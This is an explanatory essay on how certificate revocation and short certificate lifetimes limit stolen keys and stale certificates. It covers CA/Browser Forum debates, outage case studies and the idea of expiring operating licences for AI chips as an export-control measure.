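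Rivest thought stolen keys needed a separate remedy. When a CA reissues a certificate, it confirms that the name still belongs with the key, but it may not know whether somebody has copied the key. He proposed "suicide bureaus". The owner of a stolen key would send a bureau a note, signed with that key, declaring it dead. If the bureau had received no such note, it would give the owner a recent "certificate of health" for the key. Rivest saw that some owners would not want to report a leak. A subscriber to a paid online service might share the private key with friends so they could use the service for free, and the service would then need a way to have the key declared dead.

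McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, examined three kinds of certificate system and found that revocation lists were the most efficient choice in some of them. They also disagreed with Rivest about who bears the risk. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, summarise their argument that a shopper who sends a card number to a false website has limited liability, while the real merchant may lose its reputation. Li and Feigenbaum reply that only the relying party can enforce a limit when the decision is made, whatever the merchant prefers. They agree that lists suit a company server that checks many employees' certificates, but not a browser that sees only a few from each CA.

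Browser makers enforce one maximum certificate lifetime for all websites, so a bank's certificate may be as old as a hobbyist's. This differs somewhat from what Rivest wanted, because a browser cannot ask a website for a more recent certificate.

### Why a short certificate resembles a compulsory staple

In 2012 Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues built a version for websites, described in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*. A site would buy a year's service from a CA and get an address for downloading certificates, each valid for four days. A program on the server would run every day and fetch each new certificate early enough to leave a day or more to fix a failed download. To end trust in the site's key, the CA would stop issuing certificates for it.

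They chose four days because browsers at the time kept an OCSP answer for about that long. Suppose one site has a one-year certificate with the Must-Staple marker and staples answers valid for four days, while another has a four-day certificate and does not staple. At noon on 1 June, the CA signs a new answer for the first site and a new certificate for the second. A thief copies both sites' private keys a few minutes later, and both owners report the theft at one o'clock.

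- The CA revokes the one-year certificate. The thief can staple the saved "good" answer until noon on 5 June, and after that a browser that enforces the marker will refuse the connection.
- The CA stops issuing certificates for the other site's key. The thief can use the current certificate until noon on 5 June, and after that it has expired.

In both cases, the browser relies on a statement from the CA that is at most four days old. Li and Feigenbaum describe a certificate as a record of what the CA believed when it signed, and a status answer as showing that the CA still believed it later. In *Short-lived certs* (Markham, 2014), a post to a Mozilla mailing list, Gervase Markham similarly wrote that a wrongly issued three-day certificate is about as risky as a one-year certificate whose holder has captured a three-day OCSP answer.

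The resemblance held only in browsers that enforced Must-Staple, which in practice meant Firefox. But all the major browsers already warned users about expired certificates, so short-lived certificates required no browser changes. Topalovic and colleagues acknowledged that some people click through such warnings, and recommended that browsers block the page completely.

Short-lived certificates also help when nobody reports a problem. A CA keeps signing "good" answers for a certificate it has not revoked, even if the domain now belongs to somebody else. But it cannot keep issuing new certificates without fresh proof of control over the domain.

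Some members of the CA/Browser Forum wanted to keep revocation for short-lived certificates too. Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro argued in 2012 that if a CA revoked one soon after issuing it, OCSP would tell most browsers about the revocation, because no attacker would be sending them old answers. Langley (2012), in *Short Lived Certificates*, asked whether Hall was imagining an attacker who was already intercepting the user's traffic. Such an attacker could send an old answer or block the query, so the warning would mainly reach people who were not under attack.

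In the 2015 discussion *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, another participant objected to creating a class of certificates that nobody could revoke, and thought a short-lived certificate with Must-Staple would serve the same purpose while adding a few hundred bytes to each connection. But the staple adds protection only if it expires before the certificate does, and the site would then depend on the CA for two kinds of signature. The Forum eventually exempted short-lived certificates from revocation.

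### How long a stolen key remains useful

Suppose that a certificate has a lifetime L and that its owner replaces it, with a new key, after two thirds of that time. This is a fairly common schedule, which leaves a margin in case renewal fails. If a thief copies the key t days after the certificate was issued, the key remains useful for L − t days. The key is in use from t = 0 to t = 2L/3. If theft is equally likely at any moment in that period, the average value of t is L/3, so a stolen key remains useful for an average of

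L − L/3 = 2L/3.

| Certificate lifetime | Shortest exposure | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 133 days | 265 days | 398 days |
| 200 days | 67 days | 133 days | 200 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 47 days | 16 days | 31 days | 47 days |
| 160 hours | 2.2 days | 4.4 days | 6.7 days |

These figures apply when nobody revokes the certificate or the browser ignores the revocation. They also depend on the thief getting into the server only once, since a thief who still has access can copy each new key.

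Replacing the certificate early protects the site against a failed renewal, but it gives a thief more time on average because the old certificate remains valid until its end date. If the owner replaces it after a fraction f of its lifetime L, the average exposure is L(1 − f/2). That is 3L/4 if the owner replaces it halfway through, and L/2 if the owner waits until the last moment.

Revocation can protect a Firefox user with CRLite about a day and a half after somebody reports a stolen key. Waiting for a 160-hour certificate to expire takes longer on average, but expiry works even if nobody notices the theft, and in every program that checks dates. A 47-day certificate is a much weaker substitute for prompt revocation, though it still limits the damage from a theft that nobody reports.

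### Renewing with the same key

The calculation fails if the new certificate contains the old key, because the thief can then use the new certificate too.

Topalovic and colleagues kept the same key in their prototype, which checked that the public key had not changed before it installed a new certificate. The system could therefore stop a thief once somebody had reported the theft to the CA, much as a compulsory staple would, but it gave no protection against an unnoticed theft. Rivest wanted his bureaus to fill this gap, but they too would have needed a report.

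Bruhner, Linnarsson and colleagues, in *Changing of the Guards*, measured how often sites keep the same key when they replace a certificate. They searched scans of the internet's IPv4 addresses, made every two weeks from October 2013 to July 2020, for certificates that had replaced another at the same address and for the same name. Excluding self-signed certificates, they found almost 109 million replacements. About 13 per cent kept the same key, and the share was rising.

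Key reuse varied widely between CAs. In 2019, customers kept the same key in 81 per cent of replacements at Sectigo, 75 per cent at GoDaddy and 66 per cent at GlobalSign. The share was about one in eight at Let's Encrypt and almost zero at Google, Amazon and cPanel, a maker of web-hosting software. Bruhner and colleagues thought that the CAs with high shares had built reuse into their procedures, perhaps because it made renewal simpler for customers. These figures predate the current limits on certificate lifetimes, so today's shares may be quite different.

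If a site uses the same key for k certificates in a row and replaces each certificate after two thirds of its lifetime, the average exposure grows to (k + 1)L/3. For five 90-day certificates, that is 180 days instead of 60. An operator who moved from yearly to monthly certificates but still changed the key only once a year would gain little protection against an unnoticed theft. Ristić's *Consider Short-Lived Certificates* lists as a drawback of long-lived certificates that they force operators to use the same private key for longer. Short-lived certificates let operators change the key more often, but someone still has to set up the software to do it.

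Bruhner and colleagues nevertheless proposed reusing keys to reduce the load on CAs and on the public Certificate Transparency logs. A site with 90-day certificates and a 30-day overlap needs a new one every 60 days. With five-day certificates and a one-day overlap, it needs one every four days, or 15 times as many. In their design, the CA would check the domain and log a "parent" certificate only occasionally, and issue frequent "child" certificates for the same key in between. They borrowed Rivest's phases, so a browser would accept a child certificate without further checks for one to four days and then send an OCSP query. The design depends on OCSP servers, which Let's Encrypt has since turned off and other CAs may now close.

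### Certificates that outlive a change of hands

The wrong party can also be a domain's former owner or a site's former hosting company. In *DEFCON Talk*, Thayer (2018) alerted a Mozilla mailing list to research on certificates that remain valid after a domain changes owner. Ma and colleagues later measured the problem on a much larger scale and estimated how much it would shrink if certificates had shorter lifetimes.

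Researchers started with five billion certificates from the public logs and looked for three kinds of event that leave a valid certificate with the wrong party.

| Event | How they found it | Period | Domains newly affected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody obtains the private key | The CA's revocation list gives key compromise as the reason | October 2021 to May 2023 | 347 |
| The domain changes owner | A .com or .net domain has a new registration date during an existing certificate's lifetime | April 2013 to July 2021 | 1,214 |
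| A customer leaves Cloudflare | The domain's DNS records point to Cloudflare one day but not the next | August to October 2022 | 7,722 |

The three rates add up to about 9,300 domains a day, although they come from different periods. The paper's abstract gives a total of more than 15,000, which does not match the detailed results.

The true number could still be higher than 9,300. The method misses domains that pass directly from one owner to another, because they keep their registration date. Cloudflare was also only one of twelve content delivery networks on the researchers' list that obtained certificates for customers. The count for stolen keys, however, depends heavily on one event, since GoDaddy made over 65 per cent of those revocations after its breach in late 2021.

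To see whether the former owners might be dangerous, Ma and colleagues looked up a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners. About 1 per cent were linked to malware or other malicious activity while the former owner could still have used a valid certificate. This shows that criminals hold some of these certificates, but not that they have used them to impersonate the new owners' sites.

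Ma and colleagues then simulated a 90-day limit. They took every affected certificate with a longer lifetime, moved its expiry to day 90, and added up the days on which the wrong party would still have held a valid certificate. They also counted how many of the certificates would have expired before the event.

| Event | Reduction in days of exposure | Reduction in number of affected certificates |
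|---|---|---|
| Somebody obtains the private key | 75.2% | 1% |
| The domain changes owner | 86.7% | up to 56% |
| A customer leaves Cloudflare | 75.3% | up to 49.5% |

The 75 per cent in the abstract is therefore a reduction in time, and comes from the low end of that range. The number of affected certificates falls by much less. Suppose a certificate is valid for 398 days and the domain changes owner on day 30. The former owner has a valid certificate for the next 368 days. A 90-day limit cuts this to 60 days, or by 84 per cent, but there is still one affected certificate. If the domain instead changes owner on day 200, a 90-day certificate has already expired, so the number of days and the number of affected certificates both fall to zero.

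Nearly all the certificates with stolen keys were less than 90 days old when the CA revoked them, so a 90-day limit would have saved only 1 per cent of them. This may partly reflect the GoDaddy breach. The researchers also had to treat the date of revocation as the date of the theft, which may have happened much earlier.

Ma and colleagues included both results in their October 2024 slides for the CA/Browser Forum. The paper's introduction gives another pair of ranges, 42 to 70 per cent for certificates and 29 to 67 per cent for days, which also do not match the results.

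The simulation overstates the benefit of shorter lifetimes because it leaves out renewals. A site with 90-day certificates would probably have renewed on days 60, 120 and 180, so an owner who gave up the domain on day 200 would still have a certificate valid until day 270. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this affects the number of certificates, but it also affects the number of days. The exposure formula includes renewals and gives a similar answer. Average exposure is proportional to lifetime, so cutting the lifetime from 398 days to 90 reduces exposure by 77 per cent. A reduction of about three quarters is therefore plausible for sites that used the longest certificates, if the former owner cannot keep renewing.

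### Did the owners accept the risk?

Clint Wilson of Apple cited this research in a proposal to shorten the lifetimes of all website certificates. Dimitris Zacharopoulos, who represents HARICA in the Forum, objected in the mailing-list discussion *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* (Wilson, 2024) that the risks Ma and colleagues described were "accepted risks by design". He argued that site owners who hire a hosting company choose to trust it with their keys, just as they trust their own administrators, and that the company has a duty not to use the keys if they leave.

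Ryan Dickson of Chrome replied with an example. Bob registers example.com, and his content delivery network (CDN) obtains a 398-day certificate for it. Bob gives up the domain the next day, and Alice registers it the day after that. The CDN still has a valid certificate for Alice's site, although she has no contract with the CDN and never agreed to this. Under the rules at the time, the CA could also reuse its proof of Bob's control for 398 days, so the CDN could renew on day 397 and have a valid certificate until day 795.

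Zacharopoulos answered that Alice had accepted the risk by taking over a used domain. She could search the public logs for old certificates and ask the CA to revoke them.

His objection is strongest for customers leaving Cloudflare, who make up about five sixths of the daily total. They chose the company, and nobody has shown that it misuses their keys. But customers may leave a provider because they no longer trust it, and a breach like GoDaddy's can expose keys that the provider has no plans to misuse. The objection is weak for new owners such as Alice. She would have to know about the logs, and revocation might not protect her visitors who use Chrome, because Chrome's list seems to consist mainly of certificates with compromised keys. The objection does not apply to stolen keys. Even without the Cloudflare customers, the other two groups total about 1,560 domains a day.

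Zacharopoulos also argued that a malicious holder would attack within days, before even a much shorter-lived certificate expired. Henry Birge-Lee, who has studied real attacks, disagreed. He said attackers often lose their servers or their access to a domain, and victims often move to a new provider, so an attacker who has to renew may fail. He had seen attackers return to the same victim with a certificate from an earlier attack. He had also found that significantly more malicious certificates expired than were revoked, because some victims never found the cause of the attack and others preferred to keep quiet.

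Roman Fischer of the CA SwissSign asked which incidents a 47-day limit would have prevented, and nobody named one. Birge-Lee said that in the cases he had in mind, the attackers had reused the certificate within several days. Dickson argued that a lack of known attacks is no reason to go without protection, and that victims may never discover or disclose an attack. The second point is a good reason to expect little direct evidence, but neither point shows that 47 days is the right limit. Birge-Lee's cases are a better argument for certificates that last less than a week than for a 47-day limit.

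### The 47-day limit

Wilson's proposal became ballot SC-081v3, and the Forum voted on it in April 2025. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 CAs voted for it, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five CAs abstained, and nobody voted against. Zacharopoulos had wanted the reductions to stop at 100 days, but HARICA and SwissSign supported the final version.

The Forum's original rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. By 2020 the limit had fallen to 398 days, and the ballot lowers it further in three steps. Wilson based each limit on a number of months, plus some time for renewal and one spare day.

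| From | Maximum lifetime | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 200 days | Six months (184 days) + 15 + 1 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | Three months (92 days) + 7 + 1 |
| March 2029 | 47 days | One month (31 days) + 15 + 1 |

He had first planned a final limit of 45 days. The extra two days let CAs issue 45-day certificates without coming too close to the maximum. A site that replaces these certificates after two thirds of their lifetime does so every 30 days.

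According to the ballot, revocation is unreliable because too many parties have to act, and they often fail to. Wilson calls the enforcement of expiry dates, by contrast, "incredibly reliable". He adds that the information in a certificate becomes less likely to be true over time, and that shorter lifetimes make weak cryptography easier to replace. The rules already require CAs to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so he thinks subscribers should be able to replace a certificate that quickly.

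Some of this was out of date by the time of the vote. The ballot describes web pages waiting for dozens of status queries, but Chrome had stopped making most live checks years earlier. Mozilla turned on CRLite for desktop users in the same month as the vote. Wilson's argument is stronger for programs other than browsers, many of which never check for revocation. It also holds for certificates that nobody asks to have revoked, because the lists delivered to browsers can't include them.

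The ballot also limits how long a CA can reuse its proof that an applicant controls a domain. A former owner or hosting company could renew just before the proof becomes too old to reuse, and so have a valid certificate for almost as long as the two limits combined. That total was nearly 800 days under the old rules, is about 400 now, and will be 57 from March 2029. Six-day certificates alone would not solve this problem, because a former owner could keep renewing them for more than six months if the CA reused its proof for the 200 days currently allowed.

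### Automatic renewal and six-day certificates

Few operators would want to replace certificates by hand every month, so the shorter limits depend on ACME programs that check expiry dates on a schedule and renew certificates in time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, maintains one such program, Certbot. Hancock (2025) reported in *Long Live Short-Lived Certificates!* that 5.3 million Certbot installations were managing 29 million certificates for 42 million domains.

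A thief who has only the certificate's private key cannot renew through ACME, because the CA requires requests to be signed with the account key. But a server may store both keys in the same place, and a thief who takes both could request new certificates for as long as the CA accepts the old proof of domain control.

Automation can also renew certificates that should lapse. Ma and colleagues point out that someone who plans to sell a domain will probably not renew its certificate by hand, but a program will renew it unless someone turns it off. They call automation a double-edged sword, since it is also the only proven way to shorten certificate lifetimes.

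Let's Encrypt has gone furthest towards short lifetimes. In *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*, Aas (2025) gave stolen keys as the main reason for offering six-day certificates. These certificates contain no address for a revocation list or an OCSP server. They last 160 hours, and Let's Encrypt made them available to everyone in January 2026. An operator whose ACME program supports them only has to select a different profile, which is a named set of certificate options.

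Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates remain optional for domain names. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, wrote that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default, because not every subscriber has fully automated renewal or is comfortable with such a short lifetime. Let's Encrypt issues certificates for IP addresses only in the six-day form, because an address is more likely than a domain name to pass to somebody else.

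For everybody else, the default lifetime is falling more slowly. *Upcoming Changes to Let's Encrypt Certificates* gives a timetable for reducing it from 90 days to 64 in 2027 and 45 in 2028, with 45-day certificates available to early adopters in 2026. If operators replace both the certificate and the key after two thirds of the certificate's lifetime, the average exposure will fall from 60 days to 43 and then to 30. At 45 days, Let's Encrypt will have to issue twice as many certificates for the same sites as it does now. If those sites all moved to 160-hour certificates instead, it would have to issue 13.5 times as many as with 90-day ones.

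McPherrin did not say how many subscribers had chosen six-day certificates. In Helme's June 2026 survey of popular sites, 0.3 per cent of certificates had lifetimes of 47 days or less, and some of those may have been 45-day certificates. Six-day certificates therefore made up at most 0.3 per cent of the total, five months after they became generally available.

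## What expiry depends on: clocks, renewal and the issuer

An expired certificate stops working only if the relying party's clock is roughly right. To stay reachable, an honest site needs somebody to renew its certificate in time and a CA that is able and willing to issue the new one. Clocks, renewals and CAs have all failed, and one such failure affected tens of millions of people on the same morning.

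### Wrong clocks

A browser may reject a valid certificate because the clock on the user's computer is wrong. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) studied 361 million reports of certificate errors that volunteers' copies of Chrome sent to Google between April 2016 and March 2017. To find the causes, they compared the certificates' dates with Google's clock and with what Google's web crawler had recently found at the same sites. On Windows, wrong clocks caused 33.5 per cent of the reported errors, while certificates that really were out of date caused 4.2 per cent. Wrong clocks caused between 8 and 9 per cent on Macs and Android phones, and under 2 per cent on Chromebooks. These are shares of errors, not of computers, and one wrong clock can produce many errors.

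Most of the wrong clocks were slow. The clock was more than a day behind in 6.7 per cent of all reports, and more than a day ahead in only 0.05 per cent. Almost all of these were within three months of the true time. Acer and colleagues were unsure why, but suspected failing batteries and malware. They also thought some people might set their clocks back to get around software licences or cheat in games.

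If a clock is ten days slow, the browser accepts an expired certificate for ten days too long and rejects a new one for its first ten days. Errors on Windows jumped in September 2016, when Google put newly issued certificates into use at short notice.

Shorter lifetimes make such rejections more common. Suppose a site installs each new certificate immediately and replaces it after 60 days. A browser whose clock is ten days slow will reject the site for ten days in every 60, or about a third of the time if the site replaces its certificate every 31 days. If the site uses 160-hour certificates and replaces them after 80 hours, the browser will never accept one, because the site replaces each certificate before the slow clock reaches its start date. With a 90-day certificate, the operator can avoid most of these errors by waiting a week or two before installing it, but a 160-hour certificate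 leaves little time to wait.

Correcting the clock later does not always help. When Avast's antivirus software was installed, it created its own root certificate on the computer and dated it by the computer's clock. If that clock was wrong and somebody later corrected it, the certificate could appear to have expired, and the user got a warning on every secure site. Acer and colleagues estimated that this caused 1.5 million warnings a week in September 2015. Avast fixed the problem by changing the software to get the time from a server.

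A computer with a wrong clock may also reject the certificate of the server that could supply the right time. Chromium's design note *Sane time* therefore rules out relying on a secure connection to set the clock. Chrome at first compared the computer's clock with the date Google built that copy of the browser, which caught 68 per cent of clock errors in a two-week sample. In May 2017 Google added a time service. When a certificate's dates seem wrong, Chrome sends the service an unencrypted query and checks the signature on the answer with a public key built into the browser. In a trial, this caught 96 per cent of clock errors. Chrome could then show a message telling users to fix their clocks instead of warning them about an attack. In 53 per cent of cases where Chrome showed this message, the user changed the clock before leaving the page, compared with 3.9 per cent for the general warning.

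The time service was designed to explain false warnings. It did not protect a user whose slow clock made an expired certificate look valid, because Chrome queried the service only after a date error, and a certificate that looked valid did not cause one. Chrome still checked certificates against the computer's own clock, partly because some operating systems did not let it supply a different time.

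A device judges expiry by its clock, so anyone who can set that clock back can make an expired certificate work again. A thief with a stolen website key would have to change the time on the visitor's device, which is usually harder than blocking a revocation check. The visitor could change it easily but has no reason to, because the expiry check protects them. Some people do set back their own clocks to keep using software after its licence runs out, and the owner of an AI chip with an expiring operating licence might have a similar reason to do so.

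### Certificates that nobody renewed

Websites often let certificates lapse by accident. In Acer and colleagues' sample, 57 per cent of the errors from expired website certificates occurred less than 30 days after expiry, but a quarter occurred at least 120 days after. A website operator who notices can install a new certificate the same day. But some equipment makers have built certificates into their software, so replacing one requires new software on every device.

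Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telephone network equipment, did this in software that manages phones' data connections as they move around a network. When the certificate expired at 04:30 British time on 6 December 2018, the software failed and the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. At times, some customers could not make calls either.

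SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) describes the same fault in Japan, where all of the company's Ericsson packet switches malfunctioned nine minutes after O2's trouble began. The software had been running for nine months, and operators in 11 countries had the problem at the same time. SoftBank's customers lost 4G service for nearly four and a half hours, during which people could not call for an ambulance or report a fire, according to The Japan Times (2018).

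Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) names an expired certificate in two software versions as the main cause. SoftBank recovered by going back to an older version. O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service gradually to avoid overloading the network.

O2 could not have renewed the certificate, because it did not know that the software contained one. Ofcom found that O2's tests of new software were robust but not designed to catch this kind of error. It concluded that O2 had not broken its legal duties. Ofcom now expects operators to ask their suppliers how they manage certificates.

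The case also shows a danger in giving many machines the same certificate. Websites renew on different days, so a forgotten renewal usually takes down one site. Ericsson's customers had copies of the same certificate, so their systems all failed together when it expired.

In March 2025, Google had a similar problem with Chromecast Audio and the second-generation Chromecast, which plays internet video on a television. Each device presents a certificate to Google's apps. Tom Hebb, a software engineer who had studied the devices, found that the CA certificate above the device certificates had expired on 9 March, after ten years. Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away* quotes his explanation from The Register. Apps from other companies, such as the video player VLC, still worked with the devices. Google said that it had identified the cause but did not name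 it.

The error message said that the user's device was untrusted and might have outdated firmware (Cluley 2025, *Chromecast chaos*). Many people factory-reset their devices, which made things worse. Google could send new firmware to a device that was still connected to the internet, but a reset device first had to be set up through an app, and the app did not trust it.

Google therefore had to repair the devices and the apps separately. Google (2025) reported on its support forum that it began sending out new firmware on 13 March and expected it to reach every connected device the next day. Hebb had thought that a firmware update would take more than a month to build and test. Owners of reset devices had to wait for a new version of the app, which reached everyone on 20 March. Some owners instead set the date on their phones back to 8 March or earlier, which made the app accept the expired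 certificate.

Hebb warned that certificates for other Google devices would expire in March 2026 and January 2027. Some older Chromecasts had certificates that last 20 years, which only postpones the problem. If a certificate needs renewing only once every ten or 20 years, the company may never have practised the renewal, and the people who set it up may have left. The operators of a website that renews its certificate every few days will discover a broken renewal program much sooner.

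Moving to shorter lifetimes can break renewal. According to webhosting.today (2026), Let's Encrypt's planned reductions will cause problems for scripts that renew on a fixed schedule. A script that runs every 60 days works well with a 90-day certificate, but with a 64-day certificate it leaves only four days to fix a failure. With a 45-day certificate, the site will have no valid certificate for the last 15 days of every 60.

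### When the CA stops issuing

At 18:37 UTC on 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates. It had found that the certificates linking its new root CAs to its older ones lacked a field stating that the CA's certificates are for identifying websites. The rules of the Common CA Database, which browser makers use to oversee CAs, had required this field in such certificates since June 2025. Let's Encrypt changed its systems to stop using the faulty links and then resumed issuance, as described in its *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). The halt lasted two hours and 26 minutes, according to the copy of the Let's Encrypt status page in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026).

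Websites with a valid certificate kept working, as Langley had predicted in 2011, because their visitors' browsers did not need to contact Let's Encrypt.

Services that needed a first certificate had no such protection. *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next* (2026), a blog post by the website-monitoring company mySites.guru, reports that customers of the cloud provider DigitalOcean could not get new certificates for some services, and that creating or restoring some databases stalled. If an operator had discovered a stolen key during the halt, Let's Encrypt could have revoked the old certificate but not replaced it.

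A site that renews on time can withstand a halt in issuance for at most the time between its planned renewal and the certificate's expiry. This table compares typical schedules.

| Certificate lifetime | Planned renewal | Time left if renewal fails | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | After 60 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 47 days | After 31 days | 16 days | 12 |
| 160 hours | After 80 hours | 80 hours | 110 |

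A halt that lasts longer than this does not take down every site immediately. Suppose that certificates have a lifetime L, that sites replace them at age R, and that their ages are spread evenly between 0 and R when the halt begins. After a halt of length D, the certificates that have expired are those that were older than L − D at the start. If D is between L − R and L, their share is

(D − (L − R)) / R.

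For a five-day halt and 160-hour certificates, this is (120 − 80)/80, so half the sites would have an expired certificate by the end of the halt. None of the sites with 47-day or 90-day certificates would. After a 20-day halt, every 160-hour certificate and about 13 per cent of the 47-day ones would have expired, but still none of the 90-day ones.

Recent halts have been far shorter. The one on 8 May used up about 3 per cent of the 80 hours. Google Trust Services' *Incident affecting ACME API* (2026) records a halt of nine hours and 46 minutes on 17 February, or about 12 per cent. Neither halt would have caused a six-day certificate to expire, provided the site's own renewal program was working.

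Faults on the site's side are probably a greater risk, because a site with 160-hour certificates has to renew 18 times as often as one with 90-day certificates and has less time to repair a failure. If one renewal in 1,000 failed and nobody fixed it before the certificate expired, 1,000 sites would have about six outages a year between them with 90-day certificates and about 110 with 160-hour certificates. This estimate may exaggerate the difference, since many faults come from changes to a site, such as a move to another server, which do not become more frequent when renewals do. But an operator who relies on noticing an email and fixing the problem within a month cannot safely use 160-hour certificates.

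A site can protect itself by preparing to use a second CA, which takes some work, according to mySites.guru. ZeroSSL, a common alternative to Let's Encrypt, requires the operator to create an account and link it to the renewal program. Many domains also have a DNS record that lists the CAs allowed to issue their certificates. If it lists only Let's Encrypt, every other CA must refuse to issue a certificate until the operator changes the record.

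A CA may also stop issuing certificates for good. Buypass, another provider of free certificates, stopped offering them in October 2025 and turned off its ACME service the following April. Its customers could go elsewhere because browsers accept many CAs. If a relying party accepts credentials from only one issuer, that issuer can end anybody's access by not renewing their credentials, whether it means to or not.

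### Why roots and intermediates last for years

Let's Encrypt's mistake in May involved certificates near the top of the chain, where short lifetimes are much harder to arrange. A website's server can fetch a new certificate and send it to every visitor, but a root certificate has to be on the visitor's device already, so replacing it takes a software update. If roots lasted a week, a laptop switched off for a month would reject every website and might be unable to download the update with the new roots.

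New roots also take a long time to reach people. *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony* (Gable, 2025) announced plans for the next generation when Let's Encrypt's oldest root was ten years old. Let's Encrypt created the new roots in September 2025. A participant in a forum discussion that began around the start of June 2026 noted that they were not yet in any public root store (*Possible expired ISRG Root X2 cert included in chain starting ~May28th?*, 2026).

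Until browsers trust its new roots, Let's Encrypt relies on cross-signing, in which an old root signs a certificate for a new one. A browser that trusts only the old root can then follow the chain through this extra certificate. Let's Encrypt's faulty certificates in May were cross-signed certificates like these. It revoked and reissued them but left the website certificates alone, since those still met the rules. Some sites needed the reissued certificate in their chains, so Let's Encrypt signalled their ACME programs to renew early.

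A website sends intermediate certificates along with its own, so in principle a CA could replace them more often. But the root has to sign each one, and a CA that used its root keys every week could not easily keep them offline. An intermediate must also outlast the certificates it signs. If it signs 90-day certificates for a year, it needs a lifetime of about 15 months.

Some servers also fail to replace the intermediate when they renew. The forum discussion began because two companies' servers were sending a cross-signed certificate that had expired in September 2025. Participants thought somebody had configured the servers to send a fixed chain instead of the one Let's Encrypt supplied. The mistake did no harm while browsers could reach a trusted root by another path, but some Linux machines and firewalls began rejecting the sites when Let's Encrypt switched to its new hierarchy in late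 May 2026.

In *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)*, Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig (2016) point out that short-lived certificates are meant for websites and do not solve the problem of a compromised CA. They found a root that was valid for 30 years. They also describe some CAs as too big to be revoked. In March 2013, for example, one of GoDaddy's keys had signed 26 per cent of all valid website certificates, and revoking that key's certificate would have made all those sites unavailable or triggered warnings for their visitors.

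The proposed remedy was to record every certificate in a public log, along with the time it arrived. After an attack, browsers could reject certificates logged after the certificate authority (CA) lost control of its key and keep accepting those logged earlier. The start date inside a certificate can't be relied on for this, because a thief with the CA's key can write any date there.

Short-lived website certificates reduce the damage differently. If a CA's customers all renew every few days, the CA can move them to another intermediate within a week and then revoke the old one without taking any sites offline. But the wait would leave visitors exposed, because whoever has stolen the intermediate's key can sign certificates for any website, with any lifetime browsers allow.

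Browser makers therefore still need to be able to block a CA quickly, as they did with eMudhra. They also use updates to retire roots that have grown old. Mozilla's Ben Wilson (2026) announced one such set of changes in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, and it went out in a regular software release.

### Expiry dates that firmware ignores

Personal computers have a similar problem when they start up. Under a system called Secure Boot, a computer's firmware runs only start-up software with an accepted signature. Most PCs made since 2012 came with certificates that Microsoft created in 2011 for checking these signatures. Two of these certificates expired in June 2026 and a third in October.

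PC firmware generally does not enforce these dates. EDK II, the open-source code behind much of it, turns off the date check when it verifies signatures. This is sensible, because a computer with a dead clock battery may have the wrong date, and one that refuses to start cannot download a new certificate. Microsoft said before the expiry that computers without the 2023 replacement certificates would still start and install ordinary Windows updates, but would stop receiving new security fixes for the start-up process, because Microsoft would sign those with the new keys.

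The end date limits what Microsoft can sign, but a computer will keep accepting start-up software that Microsoft signed years ago. If that software turns out to have a security hole, Microsoft has to add it to a list of revoked software and get the list into each computer's firmware.

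## Operating licences that expire: designs for AI chips

Most PC owners are happy to receive Microsoft's list of revoked start-up software because it protects them, but someone who has smuggled AI chips past an export ban would not want to receive a list of revoked chips. Several researchers have therefore proposed that an AI chip should work at full capacity only while it holds a current operating licence, a signed permission that expires unless the issuer renews it.

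The most immediate aim is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some of them there anyway. A chip that stopped working a few weeks after it went missing would be worth much less to them. The same licences could support an international agreement on AI. The issuer would stop renewing the licences of any country or company that left the agreement, and the chips they already owned would soon be of little use.

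### Why an order to stop would not arrive

Chips could instead work indefinitely, and an authority could send a revocation message to any that went missing. Each chip would behave like a browser that soft-fails, because it would keep working unless the message arrived. Delivering the message in an update, as Firefox does with its revocation lists, would not help, because the owner of a smuggled chip controls its network connection and has a reason to block it. A regulator could not treat a disconnected chip as proof of wrongdoing, since many AI companies want to isolate their chips from the internet for security.

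In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are hidden, shielded and offline. He proposes a deadman's switch, which stops a machine when a regular signal doesn't arrive. The owner then has to make sure the signal arrives, so blocking the network stops the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a form of revocation, in which the authority refuses to renew a time-limited licence. The paper also suggests a milder version that always allows a basic set of safe actions.

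This is a hard-fail design. It works much like a short-lived certificate, except that a smuggled chip would have to enforce the expiry date against its owner's wishes.

### The renewable licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The paper, which most of the later designs cite, proposes licensing high-performance data-centre AI chips through a security module on each one.

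1. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for one particular chip.
2. The security module checks that the licence is current, and that the chip's firmware and software are genuine and up to date.
3. If everything is in order, the module lets the chip run. Otherwise it blocks the chip.
4. The owner gets a new licence before the old one ends. The issuer can refuse if, for example, the owner acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement.

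The firmware check goes further than Secure Boot on PCs, because an owner would have to install repaired software to keep the chip working.

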